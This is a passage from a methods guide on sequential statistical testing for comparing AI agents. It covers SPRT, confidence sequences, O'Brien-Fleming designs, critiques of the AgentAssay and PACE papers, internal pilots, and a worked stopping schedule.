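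The SPRT needs roughly half as many runs on average as a fixed-size test with the same error limits to tell a 50% success rate from an 80% one. The fixed-size test needs 28 runs, while the SPRT takes about 16 on average if the true rate is 80% and about 14 if it is 50%. In sackfield's simulation, five models each got a verdict within 7 to 16 runs. sackfield contrasts this with thousands of runs for an ordinary analysis, but that many runs would measure each success rate to within 1 point, which is a much harder task.

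The saving disappears when the true rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. At a true rate of 66%, the SPRT takes about 26 runs on average, and about a third of tests go beyond 28. The test eventually stops, but nobody can say in advance when. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this is why the SPRT never became common in clinical trials, though it overstates the problem by describing the test as bound to continue forever in such cases. Because the stopping point is unpredictable, a team should cap the number of runs and call the result undecided if the test reaches the cap without a decision, which cannot raise either error rate.

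### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the sample size was chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value, so the team can check the results after any run and stop or continue for any reason. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences for agents that play games with hidden information, so that an evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

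The intervals have to be wider to allow for this. If scores are normally distributed with a known run-to-run standard deviation σ, one standard formula for the half-width after *n* runs is

(σ/*n*) √( (*n* + *r*) ln( (*n* + *r*)/(0.0025*r*) ) ),

where the team chooses the constant *r* to suit the number of runs it expects to make. With *r* at 1.25, which suits about ten runs, and σ at 1.5 points, the interval after ten runs extends 1.4 points on each side of the mean. An ordinary interval extends 0.9 points. Getting the same width from a confidence sequence takes about 2.4 times as many runs.

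### What each design costs

Suppose a team wants a 90% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two agents, with σ again at 1.5 points. A study with a single look needs 48 runs of each agent. The table compares this design with two group-sequential designs that each have three looks. The figures for those two are approximate and use the ratios in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

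| Design | Maximum runs of each | Average if the agents are equal | Average if they differ by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, three looks | 49 | 48 | 38 |
| Pocock, three looks | 55 | 54 | 34 |
| SPRT | No limit | 19 | 27 |
| Confidence sequence with a cap | 75 | 75 | 40 |

The O'Brien-Fleming design adds only one run to the maximum and saves ten on average when there is a real difference. The SPRT uses the fewest runs on average, partly because it can also stop early and conclude that there is no difference. However, it is designed to distinguish a 1-point difference from none, and it takes about 37 runs on average when the true difference is half a point.

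The confidence sequence needs more runs because the team doesn't have to name a difference in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that an anytime-valid test, which remains valid whenever the team stops, is identical to the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) when tuned to a known alternative. For most comparisons of agents, the O'Brien-Fleming design is the best choice, because teams usually have to budget for the maximum number of runs.

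### AgentAssay's claimed savings

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the SPRT to regression testing, which checks whether a changed agent has become worse. The paper claims cost reductions of 78% to 100%, but the 78% and 100% figures refer to different things.

The 78% is the reduction in runs compared with a fixed-size test. In Bhardwaj's worked example, a healthy agent succeeds 90% of the time and a regressed one 80%, with error limits of 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed regressions. The paper gives averages of 52 runs for the healthy agent and 34 for the regressed one, but its formulas give about 54 for both. A fixed-size test with the same success rates and error limits needs about 100 runs, so the reduction is again about half. The reduction is larger when the true success rate is well above 90% or well below 80%. For instance, an agent that never fails passes after 20 runs.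 A team can plan on a 78% reduction only if it expects its agents to be that clearly good or bad.

The 100% saving applies to checks on stored records of earlier runs, such as whether the agent used all its tools or broke a rule, because these checks need no new runs. Bhardwaj's summary excludes regression tests from this saving because a new version of an agent has no stored runs yet.

AgentAssay also offers a "warm start", which starts the test's total with results from an earlier version. Bhardwaj says that this preserves the error rates if the old and new versions perform nearly equally, but the test is supposed to find out whether they do. In the worked example, 20 successes in 20 runs of the old version would take the total past the passing boundary, so the new version would pass without being run.

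### PACE and false commits

Repeated looks at the results are especially harmful in agent evolution because each search tests many proposed changes. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) uses the term "false commit" for a change that the agent keeps even though it brings no improvement. The experiments used small language models and scored each proposed prompt on the same 40 school mathematics problems. They used a separate set of 120 problems to check whether the accepted changes had helped.

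When sampling was random and no large improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 accepted changes per search. Between 72% and 100% of those changes did not raise accuracy on a separate set of problems, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points.

PACE replaces that rule with a bet. The stake starts at 1 and changes only on problems that exactly one of the two prompts gets right. It grows by half when the new prompt is right and shrinks by half when the old one is. PACE accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the bet is at best fair, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is the SPRT with only its upper boundary, tuned to a new prompt that wins 75% of the problems on which the two differ.

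PACE accepted fewer than one change per search under the same conditions. When the researcher planted one large improvement, PACE accepted only that one. A paired test with a fixed sample size did about as well, so most of the benefit came from using a test at all. Stopping early used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule.

The method also cannot detect small gains. Since 1.5⁷ is 17 and 1.5⁸ is 26, a new prompt must win at least eight more problems than it loses, a lead of 20 percentage points on a set of 40. The typical margin between published methods in the survey by Zeng and colleagues was 3.4 points. The 5% limit also applies to each change separately, so a search that tests 200 useless changes could accept ten of them. ZayxShawn acknowledges this, and also that the guarantee does not cover reusing the same 40 problems to propose later changes.

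Other researchers have taken up sequential testing this year. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lets evaluators define their own stopping conditions for comparing or ranking models, and its method doesn't need results from earlier models. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends betting-based tests to leaderboards. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. Teams that choose a Bayesian rule should still simulate its false-positive rate, because Bayesian measures of evidence are unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026).

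### When pilot runs may count

Pilot runs can be part of the final analysis if the agent, tasks and scorer stayed the same and the team decided beforehand to include them. The team should discard the pilot runs if it repaired the scorer or changed a prompt after the pilot, because those runs then belong to a different study. It should also discard them if it used the pilot scores to pick this agent from several candidates.

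If the team compared the agents' scores in the pilot and would have stopped on a good result, the pilot was an interim look and needs its own threshold. If it is unclear whether the pilot was a look, it is better to leave it out of the analysis, since only three of the study's 36 runs then need replacing.

### Adjusting the maximum from the spread

A team can also correct its planned number of runs partway through without using up any of the 5% false-positive allowance, as long as it looks only at the spread of scores within each agent's runs. For normally distributed scores, that spread carries no information about the difference between the agents' means. Charles Stein published a two-stage method of this kind in 1945, and Wittes and Brittain developed the idea for clinical trials in 1990 under the name "internal pilot". Stein's method keeps the false-positive rate at exactly 5%. Recalculating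 the number of runs and then using an ordinary test raises the rate only slightly, unless the first stage is very small.

A program calculates the standard deviation of each agent's runs around that agent's own mean, combines the two, and prints only the combined figure. Suppose the team planned 36 runs of each agent because it expected a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the first ten runs of each show 1.8, the team raises the maximum to 51. With ten runs of each agent, the true standard deviation is between 0.76 and 1.48 times the observed one at 95% confidence, a much narrower range than three runs would give. The method doesn't suit repeated attempts at a single pass/fail task, because the spread then depends on the success rate and so reveals it.

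### One schedule

The following plan is for a team that wants to know whether a new agent beats the current one on a fixed task set. The smallest difference that matters is 1 point, and the team expects a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so it needs 36 runs of each agent for 80% power.

1. Write down the looks, the thresholds and the largest number of runs the budget allows.
2. Run each agent three times for the operational checks only, and keep the difference between the agents hidden. If nothing needs to change, these runs count towards the first ten.
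3. After ten runs of each agent, recalculate the maximum from the spread alone. Then test the difference, and stop if the p-value is below 0.003.
4. Test again after 20 runs of each, with the same threshold. The team may also give up here if the new agent is not ahead.
5. At the maximum, report a difference if the p-value is below 0.048. Otherwise the result is undecided.

Every batch should contain an equal number of runs of each agent, made on the same days. For a well-established standard deviation of 1.5 points, the three thresholds correspond to leads of about 2.0, 1.4 and 0.7 points. The table shows the average number of runs of each agent under the plan.

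| True lead of the new agent | Average runs of each |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| 1 point | 32 |
| 2 points | 17 |
| 3 points | 11 |

The average number of runs for equal agents assumes that the team gives up at 20 runs whenever the rules allow. Giving up then hardly lowers the chance of detecting a true 1-point lead. If the smallest difference that matters is 2 points, nine runs of each agent are enough, and the team should make all nine and test once. If the claim is about tasks in general, each stage should add new tasks, in random order, instead of more runs of the old ones.
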